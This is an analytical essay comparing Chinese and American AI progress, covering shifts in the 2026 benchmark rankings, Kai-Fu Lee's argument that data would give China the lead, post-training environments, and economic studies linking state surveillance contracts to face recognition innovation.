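K3 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 on Code Arena, which uses tasks that a web designer might do in an afternoon. On the usual rating scale, its 48-point lead means that people would prefer K3's design about 57 times in 100. K3 was a long way behind on FrontierMath, which tests research-level mathematics. The best American models' odds of solving a problem there were about 14 times K3's.

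Clark found K3 brittle and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the popular benchmarks in a way that weakened its general ability. Tuning may well explain some of K3's scores, but its result on AA-Briefcase is evidence that tuning doesn't explain them all. The test's files are private, so Moonshot could not have trained on them, and K3 still came second in the world, winning about 46% of its comparisons with Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave a different explanation, that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. Moonshot said at the launch that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

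In hacking, K3 was still far behind the best American models but had clearly improved on GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11, while K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The benchmark gives credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash, so K3 could reach 32 percent without ever completing the final stage, running the attacker's own code on the target. The strongest models completed that stage for about half of the flaws. The two institutes called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 had limited them to a few tests.

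Even so, the summer's models were useful in a way that earlier Chinese models had not been. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but they judged K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built more than $65 billion in annual revenue.

### The October index

By September the best American models were nine points ahead. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, according to the newsletter The Code, while K3 and GLM-5.3 scored 44. K3's score had fallen 13 points since July because the tests were harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) had started adding private tests that month "to prevent gaming", and had dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because the leading models had nearly mastered it.

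Version 5 followed on 27 October, with about 60 percent of the index now based on private questions or held-out answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. K3 had been nine points behind in September, so K3.1 Pro had presumably narrowed the gap to 3 points on the old tests.

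The jump from 3 to 12 therefore came from the change of tests. Between the two versions, GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57 and GLM-5.3 fell from 44 to 32. The gap between them grew from 9 points to 25 in about a month, though as far as the published scores show, neither model had changed.

The results on individual tests only partly support the idea that Chinese developers had been training their models for the public tests and that the private tests revealed this.

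| Test in version 5 | Share of index | Private | Best model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code that a project would accept) | 15% | Yes | 46% | 28% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 10% | Yes | 72% | 45% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| HLE-Diamond (expert knowledge and reasoning) | 10% | No | 68% | 37% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks for agents) | 15% | No | 63% | 34% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
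| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks for agents) | 10% | No | 67% | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Artificial Analysis does not list which tests make up the 60 percent, but the weights of the five it describes as private add up to exactly that. The gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are not among those five. Both tests are open to everyone, so leaked questions can't explain the deficit on them. Familiarity may still matter, since Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index and developers had less reason to practise for it. K3.1 Pro came first in the world on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which belongs to a well-known series.

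Harder questions are a simpler explanation for part of the change. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent and K3.1 Pro scored 45, a gap of 27 points. If both models could also solve all 30 of the removed questions, they would score 84 and 69 percent on the full set, a gap of 15 points. The old index contained more questions that every strong model could answer, which made the trailing models look closer to the leader. Version 5 also leans towards hard science, where the Chinese models are weakest.

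New American models then widened the gap further. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day after the new index came out. Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By the end of that month K3.1 Pro had 47, so its deficit had grown from 12 points to 18. The tests appear to have stayed the same this time, so this increase is better evidence than October's jump that the Chinese companies were falling behind.

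SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation group, also ranked American models highest when it tested 19 models in November on agent programming, mathematical reasoning, long documents, following instructions and avoiding false statements. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 73.6 points and GPT-6.1 Sol second with 71.8, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲*. The top Chinese models were K3.1 Pro with 61.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 59.0 and GLM-5.3 with 50.7. SuperCLUE has no obvious reason to favour American models, and although it uses different tests from Artificial Analysis, it found K3.1 Pro about as far behind as Artificial Analysis had in October.

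Recent estimates of the lag in months are harder to interpret. Mozilla's estimate of three to six months for open-weight models dates from September, before the new index and the autumn's American releases. In November Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, but only in hacking skills. Some reports presented this as a general gap, including Tom's Hardware, which described it as a gap "in intelligence". The figure is at the upper end of the range that AISI had found for GLM-5.2, so the lag in hacking had probably not narrowed since June.

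In December Qian wrote that evaluations over the past year had consistently shown Chinese models months behind, even as people in Washington still described China as catching up. Both descriptions fit the measurements for parts of 2026. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese developers gained on the leader between June and July, then fell further behind in the autumn. They had also come nearly level in the summer of 2025, before the next American releases widened the gap again.

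### Where Chinese models lead

Chinese models lead on some measures that matter to buyers. K3.1 Pro ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and ByteDance is strong in video. In the autumn, K3.1 Pro also beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, and Tencent's Hy4 came top in a blind test judged by 213 finance professionals. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* took such results as a sign that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed again, at about the time Artificial Analysis reported that the gap had grown fourfold. A bank choosing a research assistant might reasonably care more about the finance tests than about research-level physics.

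China's lead is clearer in open-weight models. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in the autumn, and no American open-weight model comes close to its score. Among models small enough to run on a personal computer, China has lost its advantage, at least for now. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

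The Chinese companies' price advantage is largest some way below the frontier. In July, a task from the Intelligence Index cost an average of $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.8. AISI found a similar difference among models of roughly equal hacking ability. On tasks that V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

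Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier but had a much smaller price advantage. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens (words or word fragments) of output, up from $4 for its previous model, and the average task cost $0.94, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Briefcase, where K3 did well, it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. At their lowest effort settings, K3 cost $1.15 per task on the September index and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. American companies have also cut prices for models near the frontier. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at $1.27 per task, about an eighth of what Opus cost.

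## Whether access to data gives China an advantage

In the late 2010s, people who expected China to lead in AI mostly pointed to its data. The best-known version of the argument is in *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, an AI scientist who ran Google's business in China before becoming a venture capitalist there. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his slogan that data are the new oil and China is the new Saudi Arabia.

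Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, had made AI useful about ten years earlier, and Lee saw no comparable breakthrough since. In a talk reported by Stanford Engineering, he said that the United States would find it hard to keep its lead without another breakthrough, because the existing methods were reasonably well understood. Companies would then compete at applying known methods, which requires competent engineers but not geniuses, according to Fortune's 2018 summary of Lee's book. The company with the most data would win, because in deep learning, Lee wrote in the book, "there's no data like more data" (quoted in Goodreads' *AI Superpowers Quotes*).

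In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, the transcript of a public interview, he also estimates that a Chinese app has three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and learns three to four times as much about each of them, because Chinese people pay, order meals and rent bicycles through their phones. He multiplies the two to get roughly ten times as much data. If that data improves the product and a better product attracts more users, the advantage keeps growing.

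Lee's firm invested almost exclusively in China, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but he was open about its weakest point. He said that his assumption of no new breakthrough "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if one came. He was also thinking mainly of applications such as advertising, lending and speech recognition. For data to give China an advantage in frontier models, four things have to be true:

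- China produces more data than the United States.
- Chinese AI developers can use those data.
- The data make frontier models better.
- American developers have no good substitute.

### How much data China has, and who can use them

Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, compared China and the United States on five dimensions of data in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019). He found that each country led in two.

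| Dimension | What it means | Ahead in 2019 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of users | Neither clearly | Chinese companies grow faster at home, but American ones have more users worldwide |
| Depth | How much of each user's life the data cover | China | People do far more of their daily business by phone |
| Quality | Accuracy and consistent storage | United States | Hospitals, companies and public offices digitised their records earlier |
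| Diversity | Range of people and languages | United States | American companies have users all over the world |
| Access | Data from public spaces | China | City governments share camera footage with private companies |

Lee's factor of ten depends on counting only domestic users. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, had 1.1 billion users worldwide in 2019, and Facebook had 2.3 billion. If WeChat collected three to four times as much data about each user, it would have had 1.4 to 1.9 times as much data as Facebook. The comparison is rough because there is no unit for the depth of data about each user, but it suggests that China's advantage in consumer data was much smaller than Lee thought.

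Sheehan also warned against overrating the camera networks. Many of the cameras had no AI equipment, and those that did often could not store their data properly or feed it into larger systems.

Even a very large national total would be of limited use, because separate companies own the data. WeChat and the social media app Rednote block other companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, and Qian notes that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data with one another. Moonshot, like OpenAI, cannot train on WeChat conversations. Tencent owns WeChat and may be able to use more of its contents, but the three best Chinese models in SuperCLUE's November ranking came from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, none of which owns a large social network or online shop. Alibaba does own large online shops and has sometimes had the best Chinese model, but it has not stayed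 ahead of these much smaller companies, as it probably would have if private app data helped language models a great deal.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warned that Beijing was gaining a different kind of advantage by blocking foreign access to Chinese data while absorbing other countries' data. Chinese developers can indeed collect data from the open American web, while American developers cannot collect data from WeChat. But most Chinese developers can't collect WeChat data either, so they gain little from this asymmetry.

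Someone also has to clean, label and store data before a model can learn from them. CSET therefore considers it an oversimplification to compare countries by their total volume of data. In its view, a country gains an advantage in one application at a time, by being the first to have data ready for it.

### Face recognition

China's face recognition industry is the best evidence for Lee's argument. Street cameras record faces from different angles, which is what the software has to recognise, and no private company has a comparable collection. A 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company that trains software on such images can reuse what it has learned in a product for shops.

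In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether this happens. They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then counted the new software that each company registered with the industry ministry and used a neural network to sort it into commercial and government products.

Comparing companies that won contracts with companies that did not would have been misleading, because better companies win more contracts. The economists instead compared winners with other winners. They called a company's first security contract data-rich if the local district had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median district, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Their model can be written as

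y = b(k) + d(k) × R + company effect + period effect + error.

Here y is the number of commercial products a company has released so far, and k is the number of half-years since its first contract. R is 1 if the contract was data-rich and 0 if it was data-scarce. The company effect removes permanent differences between companies, and the period effect removes changes that affected the whole industry. b(k) is the rise in output after a data-scarce contract, and d(k) is the additional rise after a data-rich one, which is the estimated effect of the data.

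| Three years after the first contract | Commercial products | Government products |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after a data-scarce contract | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Additional rise after a data-rich contract | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Additional rise as a share of earlier output | 20.2% | 51.9% |

The estimate of 1.9 additional commercial products has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. These products make up about a quarter of the total rise after a data-rich contract. The rest probably reflects growth that would have happened anyway and the other benefits of working for the state, such as money and reputation.

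Companies that won data-rich contracts were better funded and had released more software beforehand, 27 products on average compared with 21, so their existing strength might explain the result. But the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. The estimate also held up when Beraja and colleagues allowed for each company's earlier productivity, the value of the contract and the wealth of the district. It did not change much when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, or companies that won their first contract in their home province, where political connections might have helped.

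The study uses cameras as a stand-in for the data that companies received, and it counts products without measuring their accuracy. The network that sorted products by type of customer had a median accuracy of only 72 percent. Because all the companies are Chinese, the results can't show how far state data put them ahead of foreign rivals. In a summary for VoxChina, the economists argue that state data contribute to China's leadership in AI. Their evidence supports this for face recognition, but gives little basis for judging systems that learn from other kinds of data.

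### The text that language models learn from

Companies that build language models start from the open web, which developers in both countries can use. The economist Stephen Roach (2023) wrote that China had for years counted on plentiful data and weak privacy protection, but that language models benefit from the free flow of ideas.

Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, according to Qian, so Chinese and American developers pre-train on largely the same text, most of it Western. The figure understates how much Chinese people write, since much of their writing is in closed apps. But developers can't train on text they can't collect, and American developers can collect Chinese web pages too.

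Pre-training also takes up a much smaller share of the work than it did. Qian cites an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent in late 2026, while pre-training's fell from 67 percent to 7 percent. These are an outsider's estimates, and they measure compute rather than improvement. But individual models provide similar evidence. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributed the improvement entirely to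 more post-training.

Pre-training still matters. Kourabi and Patel also report that Google, Anthropic and xAI made significant gains by doing more of it. But expanded pre-training still relies mostly on text that a developer's rivals can collect too.

### Data made to order

Most of the data for post-training has to be created. Developers now use reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and receives a score. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of making slides. A data company builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants or designers to write a grading scheme. The model makes slides repeatedly, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely.

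The tasks can't be too easy or too hard for the model being trained. Training compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that developers want a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98^64). If it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 6 percent, and most of the compute is wasted. Records of purchases and bicycle rides contain neither tasks nor grades, so having ten times as many doesn't help with this kind of training.

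Even suitable raw material yields a much smaller amount of usable data. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that began with 450,000 proposed changes to public software on GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable programming tasks, fewer than 5 percent. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 tasks, also taken from GitHub. For office work, there is often no public archive to start from. Simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated that a good copy of Slack, the workplace messaging program, costs around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the American company Mercor brought together 256 professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, to build one set of simulated firms.

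American companies lead this market, and four of them hold more than 75 percent of it, according to an industry count cited by Dagher. He wants Washington to stop these companies from selling to China, so he has a reason to stress their importance, but the Chinese state press describes a similar division of labour. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* credits American companies with expert-level work, and Chinese ones with cheap large-scale labelling and local-language data. Dagher reports that CNAS, which published the 2021 warning about Beijing's control of data, now considers China's data industry immature.

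But Chinese developers can buy much of what they lack. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to industry sources in a Forbes investigation summarised in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. Dagher and ChinaTalk give about the same figure, but probably from the same investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. Anthropic alone had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from Surge AI played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, though they don't measure the effect.

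Prices help explain why American vendors sell environments to both American and Chinese developers. A developer pays four to five times as much for an exclusive environment. A vendor that sells it non-exclusively therefore needs four or five customers to earn as much, and there are only about that many large American developers. ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors with Chinese customers. One of them, AfterQuery, reportedly earns half of its $100 million annual revenue from China, while Mercor earned only 2 percent of its revenue there in the second quarter of 2026.

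Expert data can also leak. In March 2026 a hacking group claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the data were allegedly on sale for $1 million. Mercor was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. It is unclear how much of the material was training data.

China's own data industry may be growing. Lambert, quoted by Dagher, found "almost no data industry" when he visited Chinese developers in the spring of 2026. By August, he wrote that the market was taking off in China, driven largely by American sellers. Chinese investors have been trying to start cheaper local competitors since at least January. In December, Qian still considered the Chinese industry very early-stage. For now the United States has an advantage in expert data, but American vendors are selling some of that data to China.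 US rules restrict sales of Americans' personal data to China but mostly do not cover training environments.

### Learning from users

Some of the most useful data may come from people who use AI models for difficult work. A programmer who rejects a model's code and writes a correction supplies a hard task and a good answer. Kourabi and Patel say that such data allow Cursor, an AI programming tool, to post-train competitive models without the resources of a large developer. Google could train on similar data from the hundreds of millions of people who use Google Docs and Sheets.

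Lee's argument about users and products favours the Americans here. Customers with the hardest work have reason to choose the best model, and their work shows its developer what to improve. Chinese developers see less of how people use their models, partly because they publish the weights. A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers does not have to send Moonshot any data. A shortage of compute also forced Moonshot to turn away subscribers.

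Lambert points out that user data could instead favor Chinese developers. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If models come to improve through user feedback, the developer that releases sooner will start learning sooner. Low prices could also bring Chinese developers many more users, though perhaps with easier tasks. Many business customers forbid training on their data, which limits the benefit for all developers. Nobody has published a measurement of how much user data improves a frontier model, so the leader's advantage from it is plausible but unproven.

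### Robots, factories and video

Lee's argument may still prove right about machines that act in the physical world. He expected robots and self-driving vehicles to be the last wave of AI, after internet services, business software and systems that see and hear. These machines have no equivalent of the open web to train on, because few people publish detailed records of how a hand grips a part or how a machine fails. China leads in industrial robots, as Stanford HAI found, and its factories could record such data on a large scale. Beijing has also formally designated data a "factor of production", a policy that Trivium China describes as an attempt to unlock the economic value of data. If Beijing persuades factories to share their records, Chinese developers might get data that American developers could not easily match.

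Video generation offers some early evidence that access to data gives China an advantage. ByteDance, the leader in the field, and Kuaishou, where the rival tool Kling began, both run short-video apps and had huge collections of video to train on. But they also had strong commercial reasons to build video tools, so their success doesn't prove that the data were decisive. Google, which owns YouTube, also has a huge collection of video.

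Having the most robots does not guarantee having the most useful data, because a robot that makes the same weld all day produces thousands of records of nearly the same movement. Developers may also be able to replace real data with simulation. In 2019, Sheehan pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind Go program that learned by playing against itself, and warned that such methods could make data less important and chips and researchers more important. CSET raised the same possibility. It also judged that commercial data transfer poorly to military systems, so China's consumer data are unlikely to help much with weapons.

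Lee's argument fails for frontier language models mainly because the data China has in abundance do little to improve them. American developers also have better access to the expert data that do help. In face recognition, state data gave Chinese companies a measurable benefit. Data may or may not give China an advantage in robotics, depending on whether its companies can collect varied records of physical work and share them before simulation makes them less valuable.

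## Whether authoritarian organisation gives China an advantage

People who expected China to lead in AI pointed to its system of government as well as its data, for three different reasons. A one-party state may be able to put money, researchers and computers behind a goal faster than a democracy can. AI may also suit central control, because it can process more information than any central office could before. And a government that buys AI to watch its citizens may make its suppliers more inventive. Each of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

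The claim that concentrating resources gives China an advantage is true only if officials choose the right technology, the money reaches teams that can build it, and the benefit of the extra resources outweighs the harm from political control.

### The 2017 plan

One basic principle of the State Council's July 2017 plan, translated into English in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), is that China should use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". The plan also sets goals for three dates.

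| Year | Goal for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | China is the world's primary centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan | More than 10 trillion yuan |

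China missed the first goal in language models. OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reports that the first large Chinese model of this kind followed in December, with 2.6 billion. The 2025 goal was easier to meet because it required a lead in only "some" technologies. By then, China led in open-weight models.

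The planners made almost every area of AI a priority. Their goals for 2020 included swarm intelligence, autonomous systems, and combinations of human and machine intelligence. Language understanding and learning from unlabelled data, which both became central to language models, were two items on a very long list. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, only a month before the plan, and few people anywhere saw where it would lead.

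The plan also left companies to choose their own technical approach, under a principle that DigiChina translates as "market-dominant". It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Qian complains that people abroad often mistake the ambitions in such documents for achievements.

### What became of Wu Dao

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a better test of state organisation, because it had a definite goal. The science ministry and the Beijing city authorities sponsored it from its start in November 2018. It brought together leading professors with managers from companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. Ding and Xiao considered it China's most ambitious attempt to build AGI. In the summer of 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. English-language reports called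 it the largest language model ever trained.

Wu Dao 2.0 was a collection of separate models. Its main language model came in two versions, with 11 billion and 198 billion parameters, and its image generator had 4 billion. No paper clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders could not judge what it could do.

Size also turned out to be a poor target. In April 2022 BAAI and its partners presented BaGuaLu, a model with 14.5 trillion parameters trained on a Chinese supercomputer. At about the same time, DeepMind's Chinchilla showed that more training data could matter as much as more parameters, and developers largely stopped competing on size. American companies had been pursuing size too, so the mistake wasn't unique to state planning.

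The state did not concentrate its resources very much either. Besides BAAI, it sponsored Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, each with its own local backers. Some companies had too little compute to complete their planned training runs. In the spring of 2021 Alibaba cut a planned run from 120 days to 35, and Huawei stopped training its largest model early. By Ding and Xiao's figures, Alibaba's run used about 12 percent of GPT-3's compute and Huawei's about 22 percent. Huawei was already under American sanctions, but Alibaba was not, and the first broad controls on AI chips came 18 months later.

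BAAI had trouble coordinating so many people. In 2022 readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in a 200-page literature review by nearly 100 of its researchers and partners. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the writing to graduate students, some of whom had only a week to write a section.

Wu Dao probably mattered most for the people who worked on it. According to Tsinghua University, Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, created Zhipu, now Z.ai, with his team to develop uses for Wu Dao. One of the Wu Dao models was an early GLM, the model family that Z.ai still develops. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied in Tang's laboratory and also took part in Wu Dao, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026). By June 2024, people in the industry had long called BAAI the cradle of Chinese language models,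 according to Jiang's *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* (2024), but BAAI itself was mainly releasing free models and tools for others to build on.

Through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the state found capable researchers and gave them early experience with large models. They built competitive models only after moving to companies, using mostly private money. It is hard to say whether they would have done so without BAAI.

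### Who paid for DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek owes much less to the state. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, started High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer, with two university classmates. He set up DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund's AI research unit, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). He refused outside money for years, and DeepSeek had released both R1 and V4 Pro before it took any. In early 2026 he still owned nearly 90 percent of the company.

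DeepSeek's first external funding round closed in June 2026 at more than 50 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025, contributed 1 billion, or about 2 percent. It had at one point planned to lead the round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Fortune (2026) had given a different account in May, reporting that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government, led by the state fund that finances the country's chipmakers.

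The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the state fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights, while the others put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. Liang has kept control, with 67.4 percent of the company after a further round in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists powerful state-backed institutions among the investors in that round. State money may well matter to DeepSeek's next models, but it arrived after the company had succeeded.

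Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google and Meta. His company raised more than $1.3 billion in 2024 from investors including Tencent and Alibaba. It spent heavily on advertising its chatbot until DeepSeek's advances in early 2025 led investors to focus again on model quality. Moonshot then cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and put its resources into K2, according to Caixin Global. Competition changed the company's priorities within months, without any new national plan.

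### What political control costs

The crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 is the clearest evidence that political control can be expensive. In November of that year, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's finance affiliate. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view for about three months after criticising financial regulators. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, the political scientist Jennifer Lind (2025) writes that the campaign destroyed a huge amount of national wealth, and that the government has eased up considerably since 2023.

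The campaign came at a bad time for Chinese AI, between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and it hit companies that had the money and computers to respond. But the harm it did to AI is hard to separate from the harm done by the chip controls that followed in October 2022. Alibaba also kept releasing large models throughout 2021.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, were milder than the draft published in April. The draft would have required developers to guarantee that their training data were accurate, which no developer training on the open web could do. The final rules require them to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempt research and products that are not available to the public in China. Public services must still uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that calls for the overthrow of the state. Services that could sway public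 opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

China's content rules mainly hindered chatbots for the Chinese public. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until the end of August. Late in training, a developer can usually teach a model to avoid political subjects without much effect on its mathematics or programming. Z.ai's quick releases in 2026 suggest that the rules no longer cause long delays.

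### Harari's argument about information

*Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) gives a different reason to expect an authoritarian advantage. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. In the 20th century no central office could process all the information it received fast enough, which Harari sees as one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. AI could remove that limit. Because machine learning improves with more data, a government that ignores privacy and puts a billion people's records in one database should get better algorithms than a country with partial records of a million.

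This is plausible for Harari's own example, medical research, where a state could order everyone to hand over their DNA and health records. It fits frontier models poorly, because the single database does not exist and personal records would add little to a language model anyway. Google and Meta have also shown that collecting data on a huge scale does not require a dictatorship.

Harari's argument also has little bearing on research. Officials with every record in the country still wouldn't know which new training method will work, because somebody has to try it. It helps to have several independent teams trying new methods, and China has them. Training a frontier model does require tens of thousands of chips under central control, but a company can control them as well as a government can.

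### Unrest, police contracts and new software

Beraja, Kao and colleagues followed their study of camera data and face recognition with *AI-tocracy* (2023), which examines whether political repression itself stimulates innovation. The paper combines data on the same 7,837 companies with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a worldwide news database. It also uses nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 security contracts with these companies.

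"AI-tocracy" tests each step of a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI reduces later unrest, and the contracts lead the suppliers to innovate more.

| Link | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest to purchases | One standard deviation more unrest in a prefecture | 0.20 standard deviations more police AI contracts in the next quarter |
| Purchases to less unrest | One standard deviation more police AI already bought | Weather that favours protest has about a quarter less effect |
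| Contracts to software | Two years after a company's first contract that followed unrest | 10.7 more products, including 5.1 commercial and 3.5 for government |
| Contracts to exports | Police contract compared with another government contract | 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting |

A prefecture is an administrative area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings. Prosperous prefectures might have both more protests and more money for AI, so Beraja and colleagues also used weather data. Thunder or poor visibility can decide whether a protest takes place, but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy face recognition software. Using only the unrest that weather helped to predict, they estimated the effect on purchases at up to 0.38. That figure depends partly on how the data was randomly split, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24, close to the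 simpler estimate.

For the second link, they measured how strongly favourable weather raised unrest in places that had bought different amounts of AI:

effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

Here A is the amount of police AI already bought, in standard deviations above the average. At A = 1, the effect falls from 0.92 to 0.69. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from police use.

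The third link bears most directly on China's technological position. The 10.7 additional products are a rise of 48.6 percent. Police contracts brought 9.8 more products than other government contracts in places with similar unrest. When the economists adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference shrank to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this adjustment removes part of the real effect, because money is one of the things a contract provides. When they used weather to predict unrest, the estimates were 7.5 without the adjustment and 4.1 with it, both significant. So police contracts probably stimulate new software, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

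The export result is weaker because only about 1 percent of the companies that won such contracts exported anything, and the calculation gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so a few large ones may account for the result. Still, the industry as a whole was strong. Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government test of face recognition accuracy that Beraja and colleagues cite.

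The economists count the new products as frontier innovation, but they describe most of them as small inventions within an existing technology. They could not tell whether face recognition drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI. They also do not believe that Chinese AI innovation depends mainly on repression.

In the 2021 working paper, Beraja and colleagues say that autocracy and innovation reinforce each other only if the technology strengthens the ruler and the ruler's demand for it stimulates innovation in other uses. Face recognition meets both conditions. Language models only partly meet the first, because they can help censors but can also produce text that the censors forbid, which is why the 2023 rules exist. They hardly seem to meet the second, since a police force can't supply the expert tasks that improve a frontier model.

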